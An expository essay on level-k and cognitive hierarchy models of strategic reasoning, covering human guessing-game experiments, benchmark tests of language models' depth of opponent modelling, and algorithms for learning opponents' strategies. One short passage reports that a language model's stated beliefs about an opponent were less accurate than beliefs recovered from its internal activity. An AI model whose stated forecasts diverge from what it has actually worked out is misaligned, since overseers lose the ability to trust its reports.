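Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed 16 games that separate the two. Each player has a range of allowed guesses and a target, and earns more the closer the guess is to the target times the partner's guess. Suppose one player may guess from 100 to 500 with a target of 0.7, and the partner may guess from 300 to 900 with a target of 1.5. The first player's guess then depends on how it reasons:

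| Reasoning | Expected guess by partner | Own guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 600 (middle of the range) | 420 |
| Level 2 | 450 | 315 |
| Level 3 | 630 | 441 |
| Rules out partner's guesses above 750, then assumes a random choice | 525 | 367.5 |
| Equilibrium | 750 | 500 |

The 88 participants played all 16 games without seeing any results between games. For 43 of them, one rule predicted the guess to within 0.5 in at least seven games. Twenty of these people matched level 1, twelve level 2, three level 3 and eight the equilibrium. Every game allowed at least 200 different whole-number guesses, so someone guessing uniformly at random would match a given rule in seven or more games less than once in a trillion attempts. The 35 level-k players clearly understood the games and calculated correctly, and their only mistake was in what they expected of their partners.

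The evidence about the other 45 is weaker. Most of them avoided obviously bad guesses, but no rule closely fitted the guesses they made. Costa-Gomes and Crawford also recorded which targets and limits people looked up on the screen. After combining these records with the guesses and checking whether each rule explained the behaviour, they left 33 people unclassified and put only one at level 3.

A model that describes one experiment well may still predict badly in other games. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) pooled 13,863 choices from ten studies, covering 142 two-player games. Wright and Leyton-Brown repeatedly fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and scored it by the probability it gave to people's choices in the rest. Nash equilibrium did poorly. In 82 per cent of the games, every equilibrium ruled out a move that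 somebody had made. When Wright and Leyton-Brown added random errors to allow for such moves, the errors made up well over half of the prediction.

Models with only noise beat models with only limited reasoning depth on some of the ten datasets and lost on others, and models that combined the two worked best. The plain cognitive hierarchy model gave people's choices a probability about 10^90 times as high as random guessing did. Adding quantal responses raised this ratio to about 10^110, and the resulting model has only two parameters, the average level and the precision. With payoffs measured in cents, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest starting with a precision of 0.20 and an average level of 1.12. That average puts 33 per cent of people at level 0, 37 per cent at level 1, 20 per cent at level 2 and 10 per cent higher.

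A third of players is a large share to place at level 0, and many other studies assume there are almost none. The estimate depends on how the model treats mistakes. If players who make an error pick any wrong move with equal probability, an odd choice could come from an error or from a level-0 player, and the data are consistent with a level-0 share anywhere from 1 to 42 per cent. If errors that lose more payoff are rarer, the range narrows to 29 to 35 per cent. Wright and Leyton-Brown take this as evidence that many people play without thinking about the opponent, although they accept that a wrong model could produce the same result.

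### Where the level comes from

The experiments measure how many steps people take but do not explain why they stop. Alaoui and Penta explain it by weighing the effort of each extra step against its benefit. Let *c*(*k*) be the cost of the *k*th step and *v*(*k*) its value, which depends on the payoffs in the game. The player stops at the first *k* for which

*c*(*k*) ≤ *v*(*k*) and *c*(*k* + 1) > *v*(*k* + 1).

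Models that penalize complexity usually let players compare all possible machines without effort. Here the player looks only one step ahead, because it cannot know what it has not yet thought about. Suppose the first three steps of reasoning take 2, 4 and 9 units of effort, and every later step takes 1 because the player has spotted the pattern. If each step is worth 6 units, the player stops after two and never discovers that the later steps are easy. If each step is worth 10, it takes the third step and then all the rest. A modest increase in the stakes can therefore lead to much deeper reasoning.

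In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) later worked out the conditions under which a decision to stop thinking can be represented this way. They do not claim that people consciously do the calculation.

### Why a strong player may play at a low level

The stopping rule determines how far a player can follow the reasoning, which is its capacity. The level at which it actually plays also depends on what it believes about the opponent. Suppose a player has capacity *K* and believes that the opponent has capacity *K*′. If it also believes that the opponent judges it correctly, it plays at level

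min(*K*, *K*′ + 1).

A player's capacity limits its play only when it believes the opponent is at least as capable. In the 11–20 game, a player with capacity 5 that believes its opponent has capacity 1 expects a request for 19 and asks for 18, which is level-2 play. This earns 38 points if the prediction is right. Playing at full capacity, by asking for 15, would earn only 15 points, because 15 undercuts a request for 16 that the opponent never makes. If the player instead believes its opponent has capacity 8, it does ask for 15, because it cannot reason any further.

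The player may also be unsure which kind of opponent it is facing. Suppose the opponent asks for 19 with probability *q* and for 16 otherwise. Asking for 18 earns 18 + 20*q* on average and asking for 15 earns 35 − 20*q*, so 18, the shallower choice, is better whenever *q* is above 0.425. This includes values of *q* between 0.425 and 0.5, where the opponent is more likely to be the deep reasoner.

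A player's best move also depends on what its opponent believes about it. If the opponent has capacity 3 but thinks the stronger player has capacity 1, it will play at level 2, and the stronger player should answer at level 3 instead of level 4. A level-2 move therefore shows that a player can take at least two steps of reasoning, but it might take more against someone else. The Berlin School of Economics' *Reasoning About Bounded Reasoning*, a summary of work by Shuige Liu and Gabriel Ziegler, explains that stopping early can be rational for someone who expects the others to stop early.

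An agent that always plays at level *k* cannot adjust in this way. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) notes that such an agent may do badly against an opponent at any level other than *k* − 1.

Alaoui and Penta tested their account on 120 students in Barcelona. They added a bonus of 10 tokens for matching requests. This makes 11 the best response to 11, so the levels no longer start again at 20. They divided half the students into science and humanities groups and the other half into high and low scorers on a logic test. Each student knew which group their opponent came from. The table shows the average request when the bonus for undercutting was 20 tokens and when it was 80. A token was worth 5 euro cents.

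| Students | Opponent | 20-token bonus | 80-token bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science or high-scoring | Same group | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Science or high-scoring | Other group | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| Humanities or low-scoring | Same group | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Humanities or low-scoring | Other group | 16.8 | 15.6 |

The larger bonus lowered the average request in every row, as the theory predicts. Some of this shift may not reflect deeper thinking, since a larger bonus also makes it worth giving up more guaranteed tokens for a chance to undercut. The evidence on beliefs is weaker. With the small bonus, the science and high-scoring students asked for more against the other group, but the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and with the large bonus it was not significant. The equilibrium request of 11 earned the least in nearly every condition, while requests of 17 and 18 earned the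 most.

### The choice of level 0

Every prediction in these models depends on the level-0 behaviour chosen as the anchor, which the theory does not specify. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) notes this dependence and formally defines which behaviour can count as level 0. Without some such restriction, a modeller could explain almost any move by choosing an anchor that makes it the best response. In the guessing game with a target of half the average, a guess of 25 is level 1 if the anchor is 50 and level 2 if the anchor is 100.

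Data from several versions of a game can rule out some anchors. Nagel rejected an anchor of 100 because it didn't fit the groups whose target was four thirds of the average. Starting from 100, every level in that version would guess 100, but the actual guesses clustered at several lower numbers. An anchor of 50 fitted all three targets.

Some predictions also hold for any anchor. In the two-thirds game, a level-1 player never guesses above 66.7, a level-2 player never above 44.4 and a level-3 player never above 29.6, whatever number from 0 to 100 level 0 picks. A guess of 40 therefore rules out level 3, while a guess of 10 could come from level 1 with a low anchor. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) uses a more general version of these limits to compare level-k with a rival theory of first-time play that needs no anchor.

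*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) separates two roles of the level-0 anchor that modellers often merge: what level-0 players do and what other players believe they do. These can differ. Level 0 might exist only in the minds of higher-level players, so a population with no level-0 players could still fit the model. Wright and Leyton-Brown report that richer descriptions of level 0 improve predictions significantly, which suggests that uniform random choice is more a convenient default than a good description.

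### Levels that change between games

If *k* were a stable trait, a forecaster could measure it once and use it in every game. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite several studies in which people's levels were surprisingly stable across games, but their own estimates varied between datasets. Using the plain cognitive hierarchy model, they estimated an average level below 1 for most datasets and only about 0.2 for the four games with more than five moves per player.

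Alaoui and Penta reply that depth of reasoning should change when the payoffs or the opponent change, and that their model predicts the direction. They apply it to an uneven version of matching pennies that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt studied in 2001. In equilibrium, the row player chooses each row half the time, even when one of that player's payoffs rises from 80 to 320. In the experiment, 96 per cent of row players chose the row with the 320, and 84 per cent of column players chose the best response to it. Alaoui and Penta used this result to estimate that 32 per cent of players have low capacity. They then predicted that 84 per cent of column players would choose the left column when that same payoff was 44, and 80 per cent did.

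This is an impressive fit for a single estimated number, but it required a particular formula for the value of thinking and an assumption about how anchors vary. The basic theory applies only to comparisons between games that are equally hard to think about. It doesn't predict whether someone who reaches level 3 in the 11–20 game will do so in an auction, because each step of reasoning may take more or less effort there.

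### Repeated play

Level-k was designed for games that people play for the first time. A level-1 player who kept the anchor of 50 would guess 33.3 in every round of the guessing game, but Nagel's players lowered their guesses. In the groups with a target of two thirds, the median guess fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. If we take the previous round's average as the new anchor, level 2 remained the most common level in most groups throughout. The guesses fell because the anchor fell, and most people did not reason any further than before. Nagel explains the changes with a learning rule: players who guessed too high relative to the previous average go lower relative to the next one, and players who guessed too low go higher. On average, 73 per cent of the adjustments fitted this rule.

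One way to extend the level-k model is to update the level-0 player's behaviour as the game is repeated. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) does this for matching pennies. In its model, the level-0 player chooses the move that would have won the previous round, and the human opponent's level may change from round to round.

The levels can also apply to strategies for the whole game. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, level 0 could be tit for tat. A level-1 player then cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last. A level-2 player expects this and defects from round nine, a level-3 player defects from round eight, and only a level-10 player defects from the start. Each level adds one step of backward induction, so players who stop after two or three steps cooperate for most of the game.

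In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) applied this approach to a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed last round. They asked people which strategy they would use and which strategies they expected from others, and classified a substantial fraction as level 1 or level 2. People with higher cognitive ability or more experience tended to reason at higher levels. In Nagel's guessing game, by contrast, three rounds of experience lowered guesses without increasing the number of reasoning steps.

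## How deeply language models reason about opponents

Researchers can tell from a language model's move in a game how many steps it reasons only if each level of reasoning leads to a different move. Zhang and Sarkar call this condition level-*K* distinguishability when it holds for all levels from 0 to *K*. The bargaining game in which levels 0 and 2 make the same claim fails this condition at *K* = 2. Every game with finitely many moves fails it at some depth, because the sequence of best responses eventually repeats a move.

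A game can meet the condition and still make a model's reasoning look deeper than it is. In the 11–20 game, the choice at each level of reasoning is one less than the choice at the level below, so a model that works out the first step can get the rest by counting down. Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed Ring 11–20, in which the sequence of choices changes direction. Five players sit in a ring, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player gets 10 extra points for picking exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, and 3 extra for picking exactly 7 more than the right neighbour.

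Level 0 picks 20, and each higher level assumes that both neighbours are one level below it. Levels 1 to 3 undercut by 3 each time and pick 17, 14 and 11. If both neighbours pick 11, undercutting again gives 8 + 10 = 18 points, picking 20 gives 20, and picking 18 gives 18 + 3 = 21, so level 4 jumps up to 18. The sequence from level 0 to level 9 is

20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13,

and level 10 returns to 20. A model that kept subtracting 3 would pick 8 at level 4, a number that no level plays.

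Experimenters can distinguish more than two levels of reasoning with two-move games if they use several different games. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the 144 distinct two-by-two games with ranked payoffs into six families by how many steps of reasoning about the opponent a player needs to reach an equilibrium. An experimenter can then look for the family at which a model starts to fail.

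### Following a description of the opponent

Zhang and Sarkar tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro on the ring game and three two-player games:

- a request game like 11–20, with requests from 50 to 70, a bonus of 24 for undercutting the opponent by exactly two and a bonus of 8 for undercutting by one;
- an auction with bids from 0 to 10, in which both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12;
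- a demand game, in which two players each claim part of 20 points, and if the claims add up to more than 20, the lower claimant gets 80 per cent of its claim and the other gets nothing.

The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the right answers ranged from level 1 to level 10. In some trials, the prompt described how the opponent reasoned. In others, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, which Zhang and Sarkar generated using a quantal response formula with three different amounts of noise. The table shows the percentage of right answers with the description before the slash and with the least noisy past moves after it.

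| Model | Request game | Auction | Demand game | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |

When given a description, three of the models could usually follow the reasoning through many more steps than people take in experiments. Their scores in the ring game show that they were not just extending a simple pattern. But the prompt specified how many steps to take, while people in guessing games have to decide that for themselves. Kader and Lee made a fairer comparison by repeating Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games with language models. Zhang and Sarkar report that Kader and Lee found that models trained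 to reason took about three steps and people fewer than two.

Earlier models needed more help. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) produced level-2 play by chaining prompts. One run of the model predicted a move, and a fresh run worked out the best response to it.

Sonnet 4.6 was right only about half the time, but at least 91 per cent of its answers in every game were within one level of the target. From level 5 upwards, it usually played one level too low because its written reasoning had the wrong number of steps, although each step was generally a correct best response to the one before. The model may have misread the task, since the prompt's wording also changed at level 5. Zhang and Sarkar described the less sophisticated opponents in phrases such as "a basic strategic thinker" and the others by level number, and they acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect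 of the wording from that of depth.

Misjudging the right level of reasoning by one can be worse than not reasoning about the opponent at all. In the request game, a level-5 opponent asks for 60. The best reply is to ask for 58, which earns 82 points. A player who reasons one level too low asks for 60 and earns 60, less than the 70 they would get by ignoring the opponent and asking for 70.

### Working from the opponent's past moves

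When given only a record of past moves, the models still scored 80 to 91 per cent in the request game but less than 3 per cent in the demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy falls sharply when a model has to infer the opponent's reasoning from its play, but the way they scored the answers probably explains much of the fall.

A level-1 opponent in the demand game should claim 19, but under the formula that generated the record it does so only about 41 per cent of the time and usually claims a little less otherwise. Zhang and Sarkar counted 18 as the right answer because it is the best response to an opponent who always claims 19. Against this mixture of claims, 18 earns about 5.9 points on average and 15 earns about 10.5. A model that studied the record and chose the most profitable claim would therefore have lost marks. In the auction, the most profitable bid against a level-1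 opponent is 3, while the scored answer is 2. This fits the finding that about 78 to 90 per cent of auction answers were within one level of the target.

The request game has less of this problem, because a level-1 opponent asks for 68 about 96 per cent of the time. Even there, one apparent error was a good choice. Against a level-9 opponent, the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, when the answer scored as correct was 50. This opponent asks for 52 only about 76 per cent of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68.3 points on average, less than the certain 70. Zhang and Sarkar describe the models' choice of 70 as falling back on the level-0 move.

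The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models cannot learn from an opponent's record. The high scores are not evidence of deep reasoning, because a model that sees an opponent repeatedly ask for 60 only has to work out the best response to 60. It doesn't have to know that 60 is the level-5 move.

Measuring actual winnings avoids this scoring problem. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, for 40 rounds per level, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z for the models. GPT-5 outscored people at every level and did better as the opponent's level rose. People did slightly worse against higher levels, and DeepSeek's chat model did much worse. A statistical model fitted to the choices suggested that GPT-5 adapted to play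 one level above each opponent, while people and DeepSeek clearly did so only against level 0.

The comparison with people favoured GPT-5 because the people had at most three seconds per move. The opponents followed fixed rules, so a player could have beaten them by spotting a pattern without thinking about their beliefs. Still, GPT-5 adapted its play to its opponent. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested six earlier models and found that those trained to reason did well when the best move was obvious but had trouble adapting to opponents. The GPT-5 result suggests that this weakness was not permanent.

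Asking a model to predict its opponent's move can improve its results even when its predictions are poor. Sohail and colleagues also used an inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work and an employer chooses whether to check. In the employee's role, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in over 95 per cent of rounds and earned less than people. Asking them to predict the employer's choice before moving raised their earnings, as it did for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and GPT-4.1 then earned about as much as people. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, DeepSeek's were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. Making predictions probably helped by leading the models to vary their moves. DeepSeek, for instance, changed its move in 0.4 per cent of rounds without the prompt and 39 per cent with it.

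### Play that does not change from round to round

Smaller models seem much less adaptable. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models in a game about contributing to a shared pot. It covered 360 combinations of six model sizes, five sampling temperatures (which control how random the output is), two degrees of numerical compression, two kinds of training and three ways of presenting the game.

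In each of ten rounds, four players get 20 tokens each and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who contributes one loses 0.6 tokens, but the group receives 1.6. People start by contributing about half their tokens and then give 0.91 fewer each round. The models' average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round at every model size, and no combination of settings reproduced the human decline.

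In the two-thirds guessing game, larger models mostly guessed lower, as if they reasoned further, but the largest model guessed 44.4 at every temperature. This is a level-2 guess if the anchor is 100, but with the usual anchor of 50 it is closer to level 0 than to level 1.

Teo also varied what the models knew about the length of the shared-pot game. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another than when the game had a fixed length, so it reacted to the type of game. But when the prompt announced the final round, it contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a level of reasoning associated with a type of game and use it throughout the game, without working out what the current round requires.

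This test is weaker evidence about backward induction than Teo suggests. In the final round, keeping every token earns a player the most whatever the others do, so the player doesn't have to predict anything. The models may have kept contributing because they were not trying to maximise their own earnings. The neutral prompt contained no instruction to do so, and models trained to follow instructions began with higher contributions than those without such training. The prompts also called for only a number, which gave the models little encouragement to calculate. Lack of memory is an unlikely explanation, because the prompt listed the earlier rounds.

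Larger models behave differently in the last round. According to Teo, a 2026 benchmark by Affonso tested 25 models in 38 games and found that they switched to defecting in the last round of a finite game. Teo attributes the difference to model size. Size may well matter, but the two studies also used different games and models, and prompts can greatly change how models play. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 openly available models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, cooperated throughout a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but asking it to reason step by step before answering reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points. Finding out how much of the difference is due to size would require testing small and large models on the same game, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

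A model can also defect in the last round without calculating anything. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was best in every round, whatever the opponent did. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, although this lowered its score. It had apparently learned the usual pattern of play without the reason for it. A good test should therefore include a version of the game where defecting in the last round has no benefit.

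### Recalling a solution or working one out

Researchers can separate recall from calculation by changing a familiar game so that the well-known answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of 100 points. Normally, both get nothing if the second player rejects the offer, so the second player gets more points by accepting any positive offer, though people tend to reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the second player got 40 points for rejecting an offer, and so should have rejected any offer below 40.

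Only one of the 12 models consistently did so, a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek R1 and the only one in the group trained to reason. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so it switched near the human threshold instead of the profitable one. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Bin Tareaf had turned off the optional reasoning mode in both Qwen3 models. The results suggest that training to reason helps a model respond to the actual payoffs, though one small model is not much evidence.

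In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, which could solve well-known games, on zero-sum games with random payoffs and no names. The model was given each game's payoff table and asked for a mixed strategy for each player. The researchers added up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response, divided the total by twice the range of payoffs, and counted a result below 0.10 as a success. This is a generous standard. In matching pennies, an answer in which the column player tosses a fair coin passes if the row player shows heads between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. The model also had four attempts at each game.

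| Method | 2×2 games | 3×3 games | 5×5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no extra training | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Single move with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

Without extra training, the model did worse than a simple rule that never randomises. Showing it three solved examples reduced its success in 2×2 games from 34 to 10 per cent, perhaps because it copied their form instead of calculating. Training on solved small games helped a lot, even with larger games it had not been trained on, although its first attempt succeeded in only 33 per cent of the 5×5 games.

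The trained model failed almost completely on random 12×12 games. But when Nie and colleagues hid a 3×3 game inside a 12×12 table by adding clearly bad moves, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time. It had learned to ignore the bad moves and solve the small game that remained. These tests mostly cover one fairly small model, which had to answer in a strict format. They also measure whether a model can find an equilibrium, which is a different skill from predicting how a particular opponent will depart from it.

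The problem was less severe in larger models. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large on repeated games. When the moves were renamed but the payoffs kept the same, the stronger models played much as before, while Mistral Large became more erratic. Changing the payoffs caused more difficulty than renaming the moves.

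Researchers tested language models on a version of rock-paper-scissors that triples the points at stake when rock meets paper. In equilibrium, a player chooses scissors 60 per cent of the time and rock and paper 20 per cent each. Many models instead played each move about a third of the time. That strategy guarantees an even score on average in the ordinary game, but in this version an opponent can exploit it by always playing paper, which wins an average of two thirds of a point per round.

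### What the model believes about its opponent

A model's choice also depends on who it thinks it is playing. Teo reports that Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) found that leading models guessed about 18 in guessing games, while people averaged 37. With a target of two thirds of the average, 18 lies between levels 2 and 3. That is too low against people, where the best guess is about 25, but too high against models that also guess 18, where the best guess is 12. The guess alone doesn't show whether a model overestimated people, underestimated other models or gave no thought to who the other players were.

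The prompts in these experiments often don't specify what kind of opponent the model faces. Teo's guessing prompt mentions only "players", and Zhang and Sarkar describe how the opponent reasons but not whether it is a person or a machine. A cleaner test would keep the rules the same and change only whether the opponents are described as people, other AI models or copies of the model being tested. If the guess changed with the description, the model would be adjusting to its beliefs about the opponent, and its deepest play would be a lower limit on how deeply it can reason. An unchanged guess could mean that the model expects the same play from all three or that it is ignoring the description.

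The level-k model does not fit copies well, because a level-3 player expects a level-2 opponent, but an exact copy in the same situation would also play at level 3. Georgousis and colleagues had models play a 16-round prisoner's dilemma against instances of themselves. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 and Llama 3.3 cooperated throughout and earned 64 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often defected and averaged about 31 to 49. These scores don't show whether any of the models cooperated because it expected its opponent to reason as it did or because it tends to cooperate anyway.

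Asking a model to predict its opponent's move can help separate its beliefs from its choices. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) proposes examining separately how a model forms beliefs about others, evaluates its options and chooses among them. But what a model writes may not be its best estimate. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that the beliefs researchers recovered from a model's internal activity were generally more accurate than those it stated. Accuracy also fell as the number of reasoning steps increased. An overseer who relies on an agent's stated forecast may therefore underestimate what the agent has worked out about its opponent.

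### What a measured level predicts

A measured level describes a model in a particular set-up. If Sonnet 4.6 plays one level too low with a certain prompt, an overseer can expect another copy to make the same mistake in the same game with the same prompt. The prediction is much less reliable if the instructions change. Bin Tareaf found that listing the two moves in the opposite order in the prompt reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

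Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes a population spread over several levels, but Teo's agents clustered around one or two guesses when they shared a model and settings. On his measure of relative spread in the shared-pot game, agents with a single set-up scored 0.109, agents with a mixture of set-ups scored 0.179, and people scored 0.200. A company that deploys a thousand copies of one negotiating agent should therefore not expect their errors to cancel out, and an opponent who finds a weakness in one copy can probably exploit the rest.

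Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026) argue in *GENSTRAT* that scores on a fixed set of well-known games don't allow confident predictions about the varied situations agents meet in use, and they generate new games for testing instead. Most of the models in these experiments are small or have stronger successors, so their failures don't show what newer agents can do, and GPT-5's success against three simple programs doesn't show how it would do against an opponent that adapts to it.

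The most useful test of a deployed agent uses its actual instructions, tools and reasoning budget, and changes one payoff at a time. Suppose a purchasing agent normally accepts a supplier's third offer. The tester can give it an outside option better than that offer and see whether it now rejects the offer. If the agent still accepts, its level in the 11–20 game will not help much in predicting how it negotiates.

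## Inferring an opponent's limits from its play

A tester can choose which situations to put an agent in. A player who meets the agent in a game usually sees only its moves, and has to work out its strategy from them while the game goes on. Most methods for doing this repeat a loop:

1. Assume a class of possible opponents and give each a starting probability (the prior).
2. Watch the opponent's move and raise the probability of the opponents that were likely to make it.
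3. Play a best response to the updated probabilities.
4. Check whether any opponent in the class still fits the moves. If none does, stop relying on the model.

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) gives a general algorithm for the first three steps. The algorithm doesn't include the fourth step, and without it a player may keep trusting its model after the opponent changes strategy.

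In simple games, a player can update its model of an opponent by counting moves. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player gets 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and starts as if it had already seen each move four times. The opponent then plays rock eight times, paper twice and scissors twice, which brings the counts to 12, 6 and 6. The player now models the opponent as playing rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each. The best response is paper, which should earn 0.25 per round. The opponent could be using many other strategies, but Ganzfried and Sun prove that a player's expected payoff against all the possible strategies equals its payoff against their average, so it only has to respond to the average.

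The prior determines how fast the model changes. If the player had started with a count of 100 for each move, the same 12 rounds would have raised its estimate for rock only to 35 per cent. Some caution is sensible, because even an opponent that chooses at random will play one of the three moves eight or more times in 12 rounds about 6 per cent of the time.

Counting an opponent's actions is not enough to infer its strategy when its private information stays hidden. In Ganzfried and Sun's example, the opponent holds a king or a jack with equal probability, the player always holds a queen, and the opponent bets $10 or $1. Folding costs the player $1, and calling a $10 bet wins or loses $11. Suppose the opponent bets $10 in 60 per cent of hands and the player never sees its card. If the opponent bets $10 with every king and a fifth of its jacks, calling loses $7.33 on average. If it bets $10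 with every jack and a fifth of its kings, calling wins $7.33 on average. Both strategies produce the same bets equally often, so the player's choice depends entirely on its prior over the opponent's strategies.

### Learning a machine by probing

Against a finite automaton, the player has to experiment, because the machine's moves depend on the player's own. Suppose the opponent in an endless prisoner's dilemma has one cooperating state and one defecting state, and starts by cooperating. For each state, it needs a rule for what to do after the player cooperates and another for after the player defects. That makes four rules with two possible outcomes each, or 16 machines. Each move reveals the machine's current state, so the player learns at least one rule whenever it tries something new:

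| Round | Player | Tit for tat | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 2 | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| 4 | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| 5 | | Cooperate | Defect |

By round five, the player knows all four rules of either machine. It earned 4 points in the first four rounds, instead of the 8 it would have earned by cooperating throughout. Against tit for tat, this loss happens only once, since the player can now cooperate forever and average 2 points per round. Against grim, because the player defected in round two, it can earn at most 0 in any round after round three.

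A player that always cooperates cannot distinguish tit for tat, grim and a machine that always cooperates, however long it watches, because all three make the same moves. Defecting once as a test gains 1 point per round in the long run if the opponent always cooperates, loses 2 points per round if it is grim, and makes no long-run difference if it is tit for tat. The test is worthwhile only if the player thinks always-cooperate is more than twice as likely as grim. A player that can copy and run the opponent's code can do the test outside the game.

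A preference for simple models makes the problem worse. In 1996, David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch proposed an agent that models its opponent as a small automaton consistent with all the opponent's moves so far, plays the best response to that model, and revises the model when a prediction fails. After a few rounds of mutual cooperation, the smallest consistent automaton is the one that always cooperates. The best response to it is to defect, but a grim opponent will then never cooperate again. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call such strategies "vengeful" and introduce a "grace period" to deal with them.

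### Predicting an opponent and influencing it

In *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (1995), Freund, Kearns and colleagues compare a learner's result with the best possible result against its particular opponent, which can be far above the value of the game. They contrast two games in which both players choose 0 or 1. The learner gets 1 point in matching pennies when the choices match, and 1 point in the "contract" game only when both players choose 1, which represents signing.

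In matching pennies, the learner can win the round whatever state a deterministic machine is in, so it only has to predict the machine's next move. In the contract game, the learner earns nothing while the machine plays 0, so it also has to steer the machine towards states that play 1. One of Freund and colleagues' opponents plays 1 only if the learner made a sacrifice in certain recent rounds, by choosing 0 when the opponent chose 1. Suppose the sacrifice has to be one or two rounds old. A learner that starts just after a sacrifice and always chooses 1 earns two points and then nothing more. A learner that alternates between 0 and 1 averages half a point per round indefinitely.

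Fortnow and Whang proved that finding a rewarding state can take exponentially long in the contract game against machines built like combination locks, where only one exact sequence of moves leads to the good state. With 30 states and two possible moves, the sequence is 29 moves long, so there are about 537 million sequences to try. They also found an efficient way to learn matching pennies against deterministic machines. That efficiency disappears if each state tosses its own biased coin to choose a move, because the only state with a predictable coin may then be reachable only through one exact sequence.

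Freund and colleagues give an efficient method for learning coin-tossing machines whose states are all easy to reach. They measure this by the cover time, the number of random moves needed to have at least an even chance of visiting every state from any starting point. The learner explores, builds an approximate copy of the machine, and then plays the repeating cycle of moves that does best against the copy. The hard part is recognizing when the machine has returned to an earlier state, because a single coin toss gives little evidence of which state produced it. This would be easy for tit for tat with occasional mistakes, because the learner can always return it to its cooperating state by cooperating once. The result doesn't cover grim, because no sequence of moves leads out of its punishing state.

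A small amount of computation can make an opponent unlearnable. If the opponent calculates each move by applying a pseudorandom function to the recent history, no efficient learner can be expected to predict its moves, even in matching pennies. An opponent's play can therefore look random either because the opponent chooses moves at random or because it follows a rule that the observer lacks the compute to find.

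### When the machines are known but the best response is not

If the player knows the opponent's machine and its transitions are deterministic, finding a best response is easy. The player can list the machine's states and use dynamic programming to find the most profitable cycle. But Itzhak Gilboa proved in 1988 that the problem is NP-hard when the number of opponents is unlimited. In 1990, Ben-Porath proved a similar result for a single opponent who draws its machine at random from a list the player knows.

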